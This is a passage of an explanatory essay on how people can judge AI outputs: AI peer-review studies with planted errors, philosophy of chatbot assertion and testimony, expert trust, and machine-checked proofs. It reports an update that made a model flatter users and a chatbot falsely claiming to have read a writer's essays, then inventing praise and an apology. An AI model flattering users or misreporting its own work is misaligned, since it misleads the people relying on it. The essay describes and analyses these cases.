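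The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to block future releases because of testers' concerns, even when user tests look good.

Users can like a reply and give it a thumbs-up without checking whether it is true, so the ratings are weak evidence about whether they could have recognised bad advice if they had tried. The episode does show how training on approval can push a model outside the laboratory towards what people like instead of what is good for them. OpenAI did not estimate how much the ratings contributed or whether the model's answers became less accurate.

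The flattery was obvious enough for the company to act within three days of the full release. If an update made answers slightly more persuasive and slightly less accurate, users might approve of it just as much and take far longer to notice the problem.

### AI systems as reviewers of scientific papers

Scientific journals depend on experts to find the flaws in other people's work, and these experts miss a lot. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews by three AI systems. They split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Forty-five scientists with matching expertise spent 469 hours rating whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

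GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of the three ratings, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best-rated human. The AI systems made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. The comparison favours the AI systems in one respect. The researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper, so they could leave out weaker ones, while human reviews contained almost nine on average.

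About 26% of the points the AI systems raised did not appear in the human reviews. In one case, an AI reviewer read the code submitted with a chemistry paper and argued that a central calculation could fail when some of its inputs were too similar. It ran the calculation on such inputs and got an error. An expert can check a criticism like this even if they had not thought of it themselves.

Adding AI reviewers brings less variety of criticism than adding human reviewers. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Kim and colleagues also found 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews that the human reviewers did not share. For instance, the AI systems often lacked knowledge of a subfield's accepted methods or lost track of information spread over a long paper and its supplements. Kim and colleagues recommend using AI reviewers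 alongside people rather than in place of them.

Kim and colleagues could rate only the criticisms reviewers made, so their study does not show how many flaws no reviewer caught. Planting errors in papers partly answers that question. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) altered ten psychology papers to introduce 100 known errors, some by deleting text. The best single AI system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

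The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion, along with the information about preregistration, a public record of a study's plan made before the data are collected. Without these, readers cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but would have to know what a complete paper contains, because no sentence in the altered paper is wrong.

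The test provides little evidence about false alarms, because the system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments and Litvak did not assess whether the other comments were right. The study also included no human reviewers, so it does not show whether people would have noticed the seven omissions.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They had AI systems review both the altered papers and the originals, so that they could also measure false alarms. The best systems caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning, and most had false-positive rates below 10%. AI models made most of these judgments, and the researchers compared them with a human's on only one paper.

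AI reviewers can also fail to check cited works. In the astrophysics papers, the Skepthical system, which had to retrieve and read the cited works, found 46.7% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. A reviewer who opened the cited papers could therefore have caught many of the errors the other systems missed. Skepthical had no advantage on citation errors in the machine learning papers, perhaps because the models' training had already covered more of that literature.

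### Errors that nobody finds

Outside such tests, an error enters the record only when somebody discovers it. The opposing lawyer or the judge discovers an invented court decision by looking it up. If a physician and an AI system agree on a wrong diagnosis and the patient recovers anyway, the medical file will simply contain the wrong diagnosis. A low number of known errors can therefore mean either that the AI system is reliable or that people are bad at finding its mistakes.

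Litvak considers using planted errors to estimate how many errors AI reviewers miss. If the reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of a certain type and then find 20 errors of that type in published papers, those papers probably contain about 200. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, and nobody knows whether they are. The method also gives no estimate for a type of error that reviewers never catch, because they would find none in published papers whether or not any were there. Litvak could count the seven missed omissions only because Litvak had made the deletions.

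## Whether an AI output is an assertion

To count an AI system's errors, people have to treat its outputs as expressing claims that can be true or false, but philosophers and linguists disagree about whether the outputs express anything. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent, and later asked whether it was really reading them. The reply began "I am actually reading them—every word" and then praised lines that Guinzburg had not written. Stone and Stojnić (2026) point out in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that anyone who calls such a reply false is assuming that the sentence has its ordinary meaning.

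Calling an AI output a lie assumes that the output means something and that somebody asserted it. A judge who can check the output needs to assume only that it means something. Whether somebody asserted it matters more when the judge can't check it and has to decide whether to take someone's word for it.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They illustrated this with a story:

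1. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable.
2. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is brilliant at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the old messages contain plenty of it.
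4. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, but an enthusiastic reply satisfies A.
5. A bear attacks. A has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything outside the cable, so it cannot work out a useful answer.

Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus never learned what any of the messages meant. Its earlier replies seemed meaningful only because A could make sense of them.

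The last step doesn't reflect what current chatbots can do. They can give usable advice about bears because their training text contains far more about bears and sticks than two islanders would ever tell each other. But Bender and Koller could still argue that the octopus's word "bear" did not refer to bears, even if it had studied a whole library about them and its advice was good.

### Borrowing reference from other speakers

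Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that people often refer to things they have never encountered. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) describes this idea as deference to the linguistic community. People today can use the name "Aristotle" to refer to a man they never met because they got the name through a chain of speakers that goes back to people who knew him. Members of the same community wrote the text that language models learn from, so a model's word "Aristotle" may refer to him too. On this view, the octopus could refer to bears without being able to recognise one.

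Steffen Koch developed a version of this reply from the causal theory of reference. In that theory, someone first names a thing, and each later speaker intends to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Because a language model may have no such intention, Koch considers the weaker requirement that the speaker not intend to use the name differently. A model without any intentions meets this requirement automatically.

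Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks this requirement is too weak. Suppose someone has used the name "Barack Obama" several times and then says she didn't intend to refer to anybody. We would doubt that she had referred to the former president, even though she never intended to use the name differently. Green thinks a speaker must intend, though not necessarily consciously, to use the name as others do. Koch's argument is also limited to names and words for kinds of things. It doesn't explain words like "every" and "not", on which a theorem's truth can depend.

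Green offers a simpler argument based on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a *phatic act*, the act of uttering words as words of a language with a grammar. If a person who knows no Swahili beyond the grammar of one sentence says "Mbwa anabweka", the sentence still means that the dog barks, and it may be true. If dust settled in the shape of the same letters, there would be no words, because grammar did not affect how the dust fell. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their outputs are words with their usual meanings, whether or not the models understand them.

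There is good evidence that language models are sensitive to grammar. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes models trained only on sentences in which the subject stood next to its verb. These models still matched verbs to their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two. But a program that put random nouns and verbs into grammatical templates would also be sensitive to grammar. If Green is right, a judge can check an output, but that gives the judge no reason to expect it to be true.

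According to Stone and Stojnić, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further and hold that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that makes assertions and has beliefs and desires. They argue that a model's design, training data and error signals can all help connect its words to the world, and that philosophers have tied meaning too closely to human speakers. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what communicative intentions a chatbot would have, given how chatbots work.

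### Which bat is stuck in the window?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that borrowing words from a community is not enough to determine what a speaker says, because the community uses many words in more than one way. In their example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She believes that an animal is stuck there, but the object is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this and assumes she means the equipment. They think most people would still call her statement false, and conclude that what she said must depend on what she intended rather than on the most natural interpretation.

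Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the outputs of language models have no literal meaning. The same string of letters could belong to many possible languages, and in their view the speaker's intention determines which language's conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. They argue that language models lack such intentions, but accept that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs.

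Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but deny that meaning requires them. Someone who wants to say "racket" and says "bat" by mistake has still said "bat". In another example, a doctor points at a hospital room and tells a nurse that the patient should get her medication in two hours. The doctor intends Mary to get it at six o'clock, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the doctor's watch stopped an hour ago. A nurse who gives Jane the medication at seven has followed the instruction, although the doctor didn't intend this.

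Stone and Stojnić think a word's identity depends on its history and on the process that selects it. During training, a model's internal representations of "racket" in texts about tennis move away from those in texts about noise. The model can therefore treat "racket" as two words without intending either. Their view seems to explain slips of the tongue better than one based on intentions, though it may not settle every ambiguous sentence.

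Most outputs come with enough context for a judge to tell which sense of an ambiguous word like "bat" applies. When the context is not enough, the judge can ask a follow-up question, but if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the answer cannot reveal what the model originally meant. The judge can still choose an exact reading of the output and check whether it is correct on that reading. In mathematics, Lean's definitions fix the reading in advance, so a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis means the same thing whether a person or a model wrote it.

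### What it takes to assert something

To assert something is, roughly, to state it as true. A person can say a meaningful sentence without asserting it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives the example of someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" just to test a microphone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides theories of assertion into normative ones, which treat certain norms as essential to assertion, and descriptive ones, which do not.

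Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) defends the *knowledge norm*, the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. A lottery shows why high probability might not be enough. If a million tickets were sold, a given ticket has almost certainly lost. But someone who flatly tells its owner "your ticket lost" before hearing the result seems to have said more than they were entitled to, even if the statement turns out to be true.

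Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) explains assertion through commitment. A person who asserts something takes on the responsibility to give reasons for it if challenged and allows others to rely on it in their own reasoning. A parrot that says "it's raining" whenever it rains may be a reliable guide to the weather, but it cannot take on that responsibility.

People who break Williamson's rule still make assertions, just as drivers who break the speed limit are still driving. So a chatbot's false answers don't show that it can't make assertions. The dispute is mostly about whether such rules and commitments can apply to a chatbot.

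Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take the possibility seriously:

- Being informative is arguably part of a chatbot's function, and people use chatbots because their outputs are often informative.
- Chatbots seem to do different things with words. A false statement in a factual answer is an error, but one in a short story is not.
- Chatbots usually defend their statements when challenged, explain them, avoid contradicting them and withdraw them when shown to be wrong.

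In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for an AI system to make assertions. Its outputs must have a *descriptive function*, roughly meaning that their purpose is to be true or informative. The people it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. Butlin and Viebahn argue that models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but fail the second.

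Williams and Bayne explain that a sanction in this sense requires that people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings, and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. The thermometer responds to its loss of credibility, but the loss does it no harm, so the reports are not a sanction. Butlin and Viebahn think a chatbot would probably need to be conscious, or to care about something, before a loss of credibility could be bad for it.

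Williams and Bayne reply that assertion may come in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day may only partly understand the word and has little grasp of what others know. It is also unclear whether losing credibility is bad for the toddler. They call such speech *proto-assertion* and argue that chatbots produce it too, though with different strengths and weaknesses from toddlers. They cite work with truth probes as evidence that chatbots have something like beliefs. They exclude the self-calibrating thermometer because it cannot explain its readings or switch from reporting a temperature to telling a story.

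Their view fits the mixed evidence better than a simple yes or no, but a judge cannot use it to work out how much to trust an output. A parent who hears "zoo!" relies partly on knowing where the family planned to go that day. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar disease has no such background knowledge.

### A speaker behind the machine

Even if a chatbot cannot make assertions, people may be able to make them through it. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to an eight-year-old girl asking for flour because her father sent her to buy it. The father is responsible for the request. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system writes. Similarly, the linguist Emily Bender (2024) says a calculator's answers probably represent the intentions of its designers, but she finds that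 connection too tenuous for a conversational program like ELIZA, from the 1960s.

This account fits some of the mathematics of 2026. OpenAI published its model's October manuscripts and withdrew three of them, so readers had an organisation to hold responsible. But when Liam Price got a proof from ChatGPT with a single prompt, presumably nobody at OpenAI knew the proof existed. Lawyers who file briefs citing invented court decisions are responsible for those claims because they adopted the text as their own.

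Williams and Bayne report two objections to treating all chatbot outputs as speech on someone else's behalf. First, in an ordinary conversation with a general-purpose chatbot, it is often unclear whom the chatbot speaks for. Second, if the chatbot is merely a conduit, like someone reading out a script, the theory ignores how much of the answer the chatbot composes. If it has more freedom, like a spokesperson who decides how to present an employer's view, it seems to make assertions of its own, which again raises the question of whether it can. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also argues that proxy accounts leave nobody responsible for some chatbot speech, so either the chatbot is not really speaking or people need a broader idea of responsibility.

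### Chatbots as make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless but argues that people treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience will imagine a dagger, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. In the same way, a chatbot's text can be a prop in an imagined conversation.

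Make-believe can also convey facts. If someone says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is. Similarly, when Siri answers a question about the capital of Burkina Faso with "Ouagadougou", the user can imagine a speaker giving that answer and learn what the capital is.

Mallory uses this account to defend Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary. The secretary had watched Weizenbaum work on his program ELIZA for months, yet she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum saw such behaviour as delusional. Mallory thinks she could have imagined a confidant while knowing that ELIZA was a program.

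Williams and Bayne object that Mallory treats the difference between a chatbot and a calculator as only a difference in how well each works as a prop. Someone judging a chatbot's output also cannot settle whether it is correct by imagining a speaker behind it. Picturing Italy as a boot helps people find Crotone because Italy really has roughly that shape. Similarly, a chatbot's answers are useful only where its training has made them match the facts, and users cannot find out where that is by pretending to talk to somebody.

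### Indifference to truth

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argues that ChatGPT's outputs are bullshit in the sense analysed by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar cares what the truth is and tries to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true. For example, a politician might tell every town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether this is true. The paper classes ChatGPT's outputs as at least *soft bullshit*, which requires indifference to the truth but no intention to mislead anyone about what the speaker is doing. *Hard bullshit* requires that intention, which a system without mental states could not have.

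Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees with much of this but doubts that Frankfurt's definition fits a machine. If a model has no mental states, it may be unable to say anything in the ordinary sense, and so cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Fisher therefore proposes a definition that does not mention attitudes, under which a model bullshits when it answers a factual question with a claim it has not first assessed for truth.

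On this definition, a model can stop bullshitting. In October 2023 Fisher gave ChatGPT a prompt about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it produced a detailed story in which Major emerged soaked and smiling. In November it replied to the same prompt that there was no known record of the incident. Fisher suspected that ChatGPT had begun to check its possible outputs, but two answers to one prompt cannot establish that, because the later version might have learned to be more cautious about odd questions.

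An answer can be bullshit on either definition and still be true, so calling it bullshit adds little once a judge has checked it. In *Output first*, Wyatt proposes deciding whether models bullshit by the quality of their outputs rather than by Frankfurt's idea of indifference. That test works for judges who can assess quality, but for those who can't, it matters more whether anything in the process made the answer likely to be true.

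### What later training changes

Several of these arguments depend on how developers train a model. A model usually first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and further training then turns it into a chatbot. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from the first stage that a model only ever predicts words, a mistake they call the *redescription fallacy*. Later training can give a model new functions, and predicting text may require abilities that nobody deliberately taught.

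Whether a model meets Butlin and Viebahn's first requirement depends on its later training. They argue that a model that has learned only to predict text has no descriptive function, but that fine-tuning for correctness may provide one. It is less clear that fine-tuning for human approval is enough. *The Polite Liar (2025)* argues that RLHF rewards a model for giving people the answers they want even when it has no basis for them, as when it states the time of a meeting without access to a calendar. A model rewarded for correct mathematical answers, as in Kirchner and colleagues' first experiment, is harder to describe as indifferent to truth. Even so, it may learn to be accurate in mathematics without becoming more accurate about history.

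The octopus argument concerns systems that learn only from text. Many leading models now also process images and sound, so their word "bear" has some connection to pictures of bears. People who accept Mandelkern and Linzen's reply don't think that connection is necessary. Green's argument depends on sensitivity to grammar, which models already acquire when they learn to predict text.

Later training does less to weaken arguments from intention. According to Stone and Stojnić, RLHF teaches a model to produce text that raters prefer, which is different from intending to convey a particular thought to a particular person. They think that adding retrieved documents, step-by-step reasoning or software agents does not change this. Butlin and Viebahn's requirement that losing credibility be bad for the speaker also still applies. Training can make a model respond to corrections without giving it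 anything to lose, as with the thermometer.

### Testimony or an instrument reading

None of these disputes prevents a judge from checking an output within their competence. Anyone with a map can check whether Ouagadougou is in Burkina Faso, no matter if the sentence saying so came from a geographer, a chatbot or cracks in a rock. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the judge can check the claim the sentence would express if a person had written it.

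The source matters more when the judge accepts an output without checking it. *The Inconsistency Critique (2026)* draws on a distinction between an *informant* and a *mere source*. People ask whether an informant is sincere and in a position to know, and they can challenge what the informant says. They ask whether a mere source, such as a thermometer, is calibrated.

Boaz Miller and Ori Freiman see little difference between human assertions and some machine outputs. They ask why an airport employee's loudspeaker announcement would be an assertion if the same announcement by a computer is not, since passengers learn the same thing from both in what seems to be the same way. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, answers that people who assert something give their word. They take the listener's aims into account and try to get things right for that person,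 who owes them respect in return. Almotahari argues that nobody owes a language model such respect, so models cannot give their word and may be more like reliable clocks.

The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* adds that people who assert something in public should stake some of their reputation on it. Two identical texts can therefore deserve different responses if different processes produced them.

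Whether an AI output is an assertion affects what a judge can learn from its retraction. When a careful person withdraws a claim, listeners have some reason to believe the corrected version. After Guinzburg pointed out the invented quotations, ChatGPT generated an apology that included a promise of "a full, honest response" and an explanation that it could usually read articles on one website but not on another. According to Stone and Stojnić, it had not read the articles on either, so the apology also needed checking.

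Treating a chatbot as an instrument avoids that mistake, but instruments need calibration. GPT-6 Astra's high score on GPQA Diamond is a calibration record for science questions with known answers. It is much weaker evidence of accuracy on questions that no expert can answer, just as testing a thermometer between 0 and 100 degrees is weak evidence of its accuracy at 1,000. RLHF can also undermine the chatbot's reliability as an instrument by pushing it towards answers that people like.

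Much of what a chatbot has learned comes from human testimony, but that does not make its outputs testimony. *Grounding Without Corrective Control (2026)* predicts that training preserves general patterns in people's statements better than who made them, where they came from and what reasons there were to doubt them. Someone judging a chatbot's claim may therefore lack information that would have helped them assess the original speaker.

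A chatbot's statements about itself are especially hard to use as evidence. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, notes that models usually deny being conscious, may affirm it when told to ignore their guidelines, and often describe a human lifestyle when asked to write a diary. Šekrst argues that a model's report of its own state is evidence of that state only if the words refer to the state and the state helps cause the report. The same test applies when a chatbot says it has read a document or checked a calculation. A log of the files it opened would be better evidence than its own account.

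A person who needs testimony can ask someone to take responsibility for the output. A patient might ask a physician to confirm a chatbot's diagnosis. The physician's word helps only if they have assessed the diagnosis themselves, and the patient still has to decide whether to believe the physician.

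## What a person must know or understand to judge an expert

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. He argues that only another doctor could, because the examiner would have to judge whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether the treatments are right. A general understanding of what knowledge is would not be enough.

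If Socrates is right, people who most need an expert are least able to choose one. Someone who could test an AI system's medical advice in this way would hardly need it.

### Relying on reasons one does not have

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that relying on experts can be rational because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, without knowing or even understanding those reasons. Hardwig believed in relativity but lacked the mathematics to read the work that supports it. People who insisted on checking everything themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who deferred. Laypeople may raise objections, but the expert has to judge whether the objections are any good. The main exception is when laypeople have grounds to think that the expert is biased or dishonest.

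Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the authors could not have explained how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig argues that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the team as a whole knows it.

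Hardwig also held that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim, since the case for relativity does not get stronger when one more person hears that physicists have evidence for it. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues that such reasons are evidence.

Hardwig argues that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. For each part of the physics experiment, there was someone on the team who had worked with it. But nobody had read the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so trust in that proof ended with the programs that checked it. Much of the later dispute about unread proofs is over whether a chain of trust can end with a program.

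### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks what a novice can do when two experts disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence that might favour one of them: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. If AI systems have no beliefs, they are not experts in this sense. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* discusses a newer definition that they may fit, in which an expert is someone able to help laypeople cognitively. Under either definition, the user still has to find out whether the AI's answers are right.

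A novice who can follow an argument may accept its conclusion on the merits. Goldman calls this direct justification and thinks it is hard to get, because novices usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true. Indirect justification requires less of them. For example, if one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more.

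A debate between AI systems can give a judge both direct and indirect grounds for a verdict. The grounds are direct if the judge reads a decisive quotation from a hidden story, and indirect if the judge notices only that a debater had a reply to everything. Obfuscated arguments undermine indirect grounds, because an honest debater who can't say which step of the opponent's argument is wrong will look like the weaker expert.

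Quick, smooth replies may be a sign of mastery, but Goldman warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them too. AI systems write quickly and fluently whether or not they are right, so their manner is very weak evidence of correctness. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is especially untrustworthy where there is a lucrative market for a convincing one. RLHF creates a similar incentive, because it rewards whatever manner raters find convincing.

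### When agreement adds nothing

Agreement among experts is worth more when they form their opinions separately. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts each believing it. A novice who learns that both believe H should multiply the odds in its favour by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

Here P(X | H) is the probability that the first expert believes the claim if it is true. If the second expert blindly follows the first, the second fraction is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a second expert who follows the first only 80% of the time, if that rate is the same for true and false claims.

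Suppose a model endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and a user thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If the model endorses the claim, the probability that it is true rises to 90%. If a second, equally accurate model with independent errors also endorses it, the probability rises to almost 99%. But if the second model endorses 95% of the true claims that the first endorsed and 60% of the false ones, its endorsement raises the probability only to about 93%.

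*When the Judge Changes* found that AI models tend to share errors, so their agreement is probably more like that last case than the independent one.

Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can support the first expert's conclusion. The second expert may have reached it independently, for example through a separate experiment, or may have examined the first expert's reasons critically and looked for objections the first had missed. A user of AI systems may therefore gain more from checking an answer by a different method than from asking more models. One model that retrieves the data and repeats a calculation is probably better confirmation than five that answer the same prompt from memory.

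### Credentials, interests and track records

Credentials are a kind of agreement too, since a medical degree shows that established doctors were satisfied with the candidate. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is an examination score, but the same score can mean different things for a person and a model. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, point out that examinations for people assume that candidates have not memorised a huge library of examples. A model's training data may include the exact questions. Memorisation does not explain proofs of conjectures that nobody had proved before, so the results of 2026 are better evidence of mathematical ability than examination scores.

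Goldman thinks novices can also extend their trust from proven experts to the people those experts trained. Extending trust from one version of an AI model to the next is riskier. For example, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users more.

Novices can often find out about an expert's interests more easily than about the expert's competence. Goldman cites a study which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports on cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A company that announces its own model's achievements has a comparable interest. The model itself may have no interests, but training can bias it by rewarding answers that please people. If all the leading models share a bias, comparing them will not reveal it. Goldman notes the same difficulty with biases that affect a whole profession.

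A track record may be the novice's best evidence, and Goldman uses it to answer Socrates. Ordinary people today cannot say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have special knowledge, even if the novice has no idea how it works. Similarly, people who are not doctors can see whether a doctor's patients recover faster than untreated ones.

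A track record is easier to build for an AI system than for a human expert, because researchers can give a model thousands of questions in a day. But a track record can include only questions whose answers somebody eventually learns.

Tanswell and Berg doubt that even a perfect record would justify trusting a model's mathematics in the way mathematicians trust a proof. They adapt a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. *Quus* is an invented operation that gives the same results as addition until the total passes some enormous number, and different results after that. If nobody has tested sums that large, a model that learned quus has the same record as one that learned addition. People also learn addition from limited examples, but they share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely diverge in this way. Tanswell and Berg think nobody has comparable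 grounds for trusting an AI model.

This argument shows that a track record doesn't guarantee that the next answer will be correct, but a user can still estimate how often a model errs on questions much like the tested ones. A proof checker such as Lean also removes the worry about quus inside a formal proof, because Lean defines addition the same way for numbers of any size.

### Knowing that and understanding why

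The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that he would not need a calculator to reject a claim that 131 times 137 is four million, because the product of two odd numbers is never even. For Buzzard, understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. Someone who reads 17,947 off a calculator knows the product, but may not notice if the calculator goes wrong.

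Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether mathematicians can do without this kind of understanding when a machine does the checking. The dispute began with the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof with more than a thousand cases, too many to work through without a computer. Two years later, Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this proof meant changing what counts as one. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct the argument in four steps:

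1. A traditional proof is convincing, formalisable and *surveyable*, which roughly means that a person can go through it and verify it.
2. Nobody could verify the computer's part of this proof in a lifetime.
3. Confidence in that part depends on facts about how the machine works, so running the program is a kind of experiment.
4. People therefore know the theorem partly from experience, as they know the results of natural science, and the concept of proof has to change to allow for this.

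Secco and Pereira object that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking it step by step. Following Bassler, they distinguish *local surveyability*, the possibility of checking each step, from *global surveyability*, the possibility of grasping why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Lean can check each step of a long proof, but that doesn't give anyone a global grasp of it.

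Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko that the computer had changed how people check proofs, not what a proof is. He argued that a proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if only one brilliant mathematician, or none, can follow it. Detlefsen and Luker thought even the checking was not new, because a long hand calculation also depends on somebody having done it correctly. Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem partly from experience. He added that a computer's report of having found a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

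Surveyability would also exclude some proofs that mathematicians accept. Tanswell and Berg mention the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. Even mathematicians who worked on it believe it contains many errors, though they expect specialists to be able to fix them. Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of Kepler's conjecture relied heavily on computer calculations. After four years, its 12 referees were 99% certain that it was correct but could not check all the calculations, according to Riehl, in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*

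However, a highly reliable test is not necessarily a proof. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a large number is prime by running trials with randomly chosen numbers. A number that is not prime passes each trial at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that it passes 20 independent trials is below one in a trillion. Many long proofs are probably more likely than that to contain an error, but mathematicians do not count the test as a proof of primality. Tanswell and Berg cite Kenny Easwaran's explanation that a proof must be *transferable*, meaning that an expert can become convinced by considering its steps alone. Someone who reads a record of the test must also trust that the numbers were chosen at random.

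Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, similarly accepts using machines to amplify human reasoning and denies that they make mathematics empirical. Extensive calculations had long suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. The 2026 Lean proof differs from those calculations because it contains every step of a deduction, even if no person could consider them all.

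### Are unread proofs proofs?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can understand and share. They accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, but argue that such proofs still give mathematicians reasons that don't rest on anyone's word, because a reader can in principle check the argument independently.

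The volunteers who compiled the Riemann proof could say that they did not take Alpöge's word for it either. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat their check. They had to trust the checking programs, just as a person working through a long proof alone has to trust their own memory and attention.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls believing them on this basis "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman claims to know a result only after studying it and becoming personally convinced. In one of the essay's examples, people try to picture a straight line crossing a circle a third time and end up convinced that it can't. Friedman thinks Lean mechanises this kind of scepticism but is an unsatisfying substitute for it.

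Hardwig and Friedman agree that believing on authority can be reasonable, but disagree about whether such beliefs are knowledge. Mathematicians regularly build on theorems whose proofs they have not checked, and by Friedman's demanding standard they would not know that those theorems are true.

Some critics of AI-written proofs care less about certainty than about ideas. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, opens with Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis describes a theorem from a preprint he never submitted to a journal. It was straightforward to prove, but finding concepts that made it easy to express was hard. Those concepts later appeared in a 700-page book. Lean can verify a theorem that uses a new definition, but it can't check whether the definition is worth having. Weatherall and Wolfson,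 in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value.

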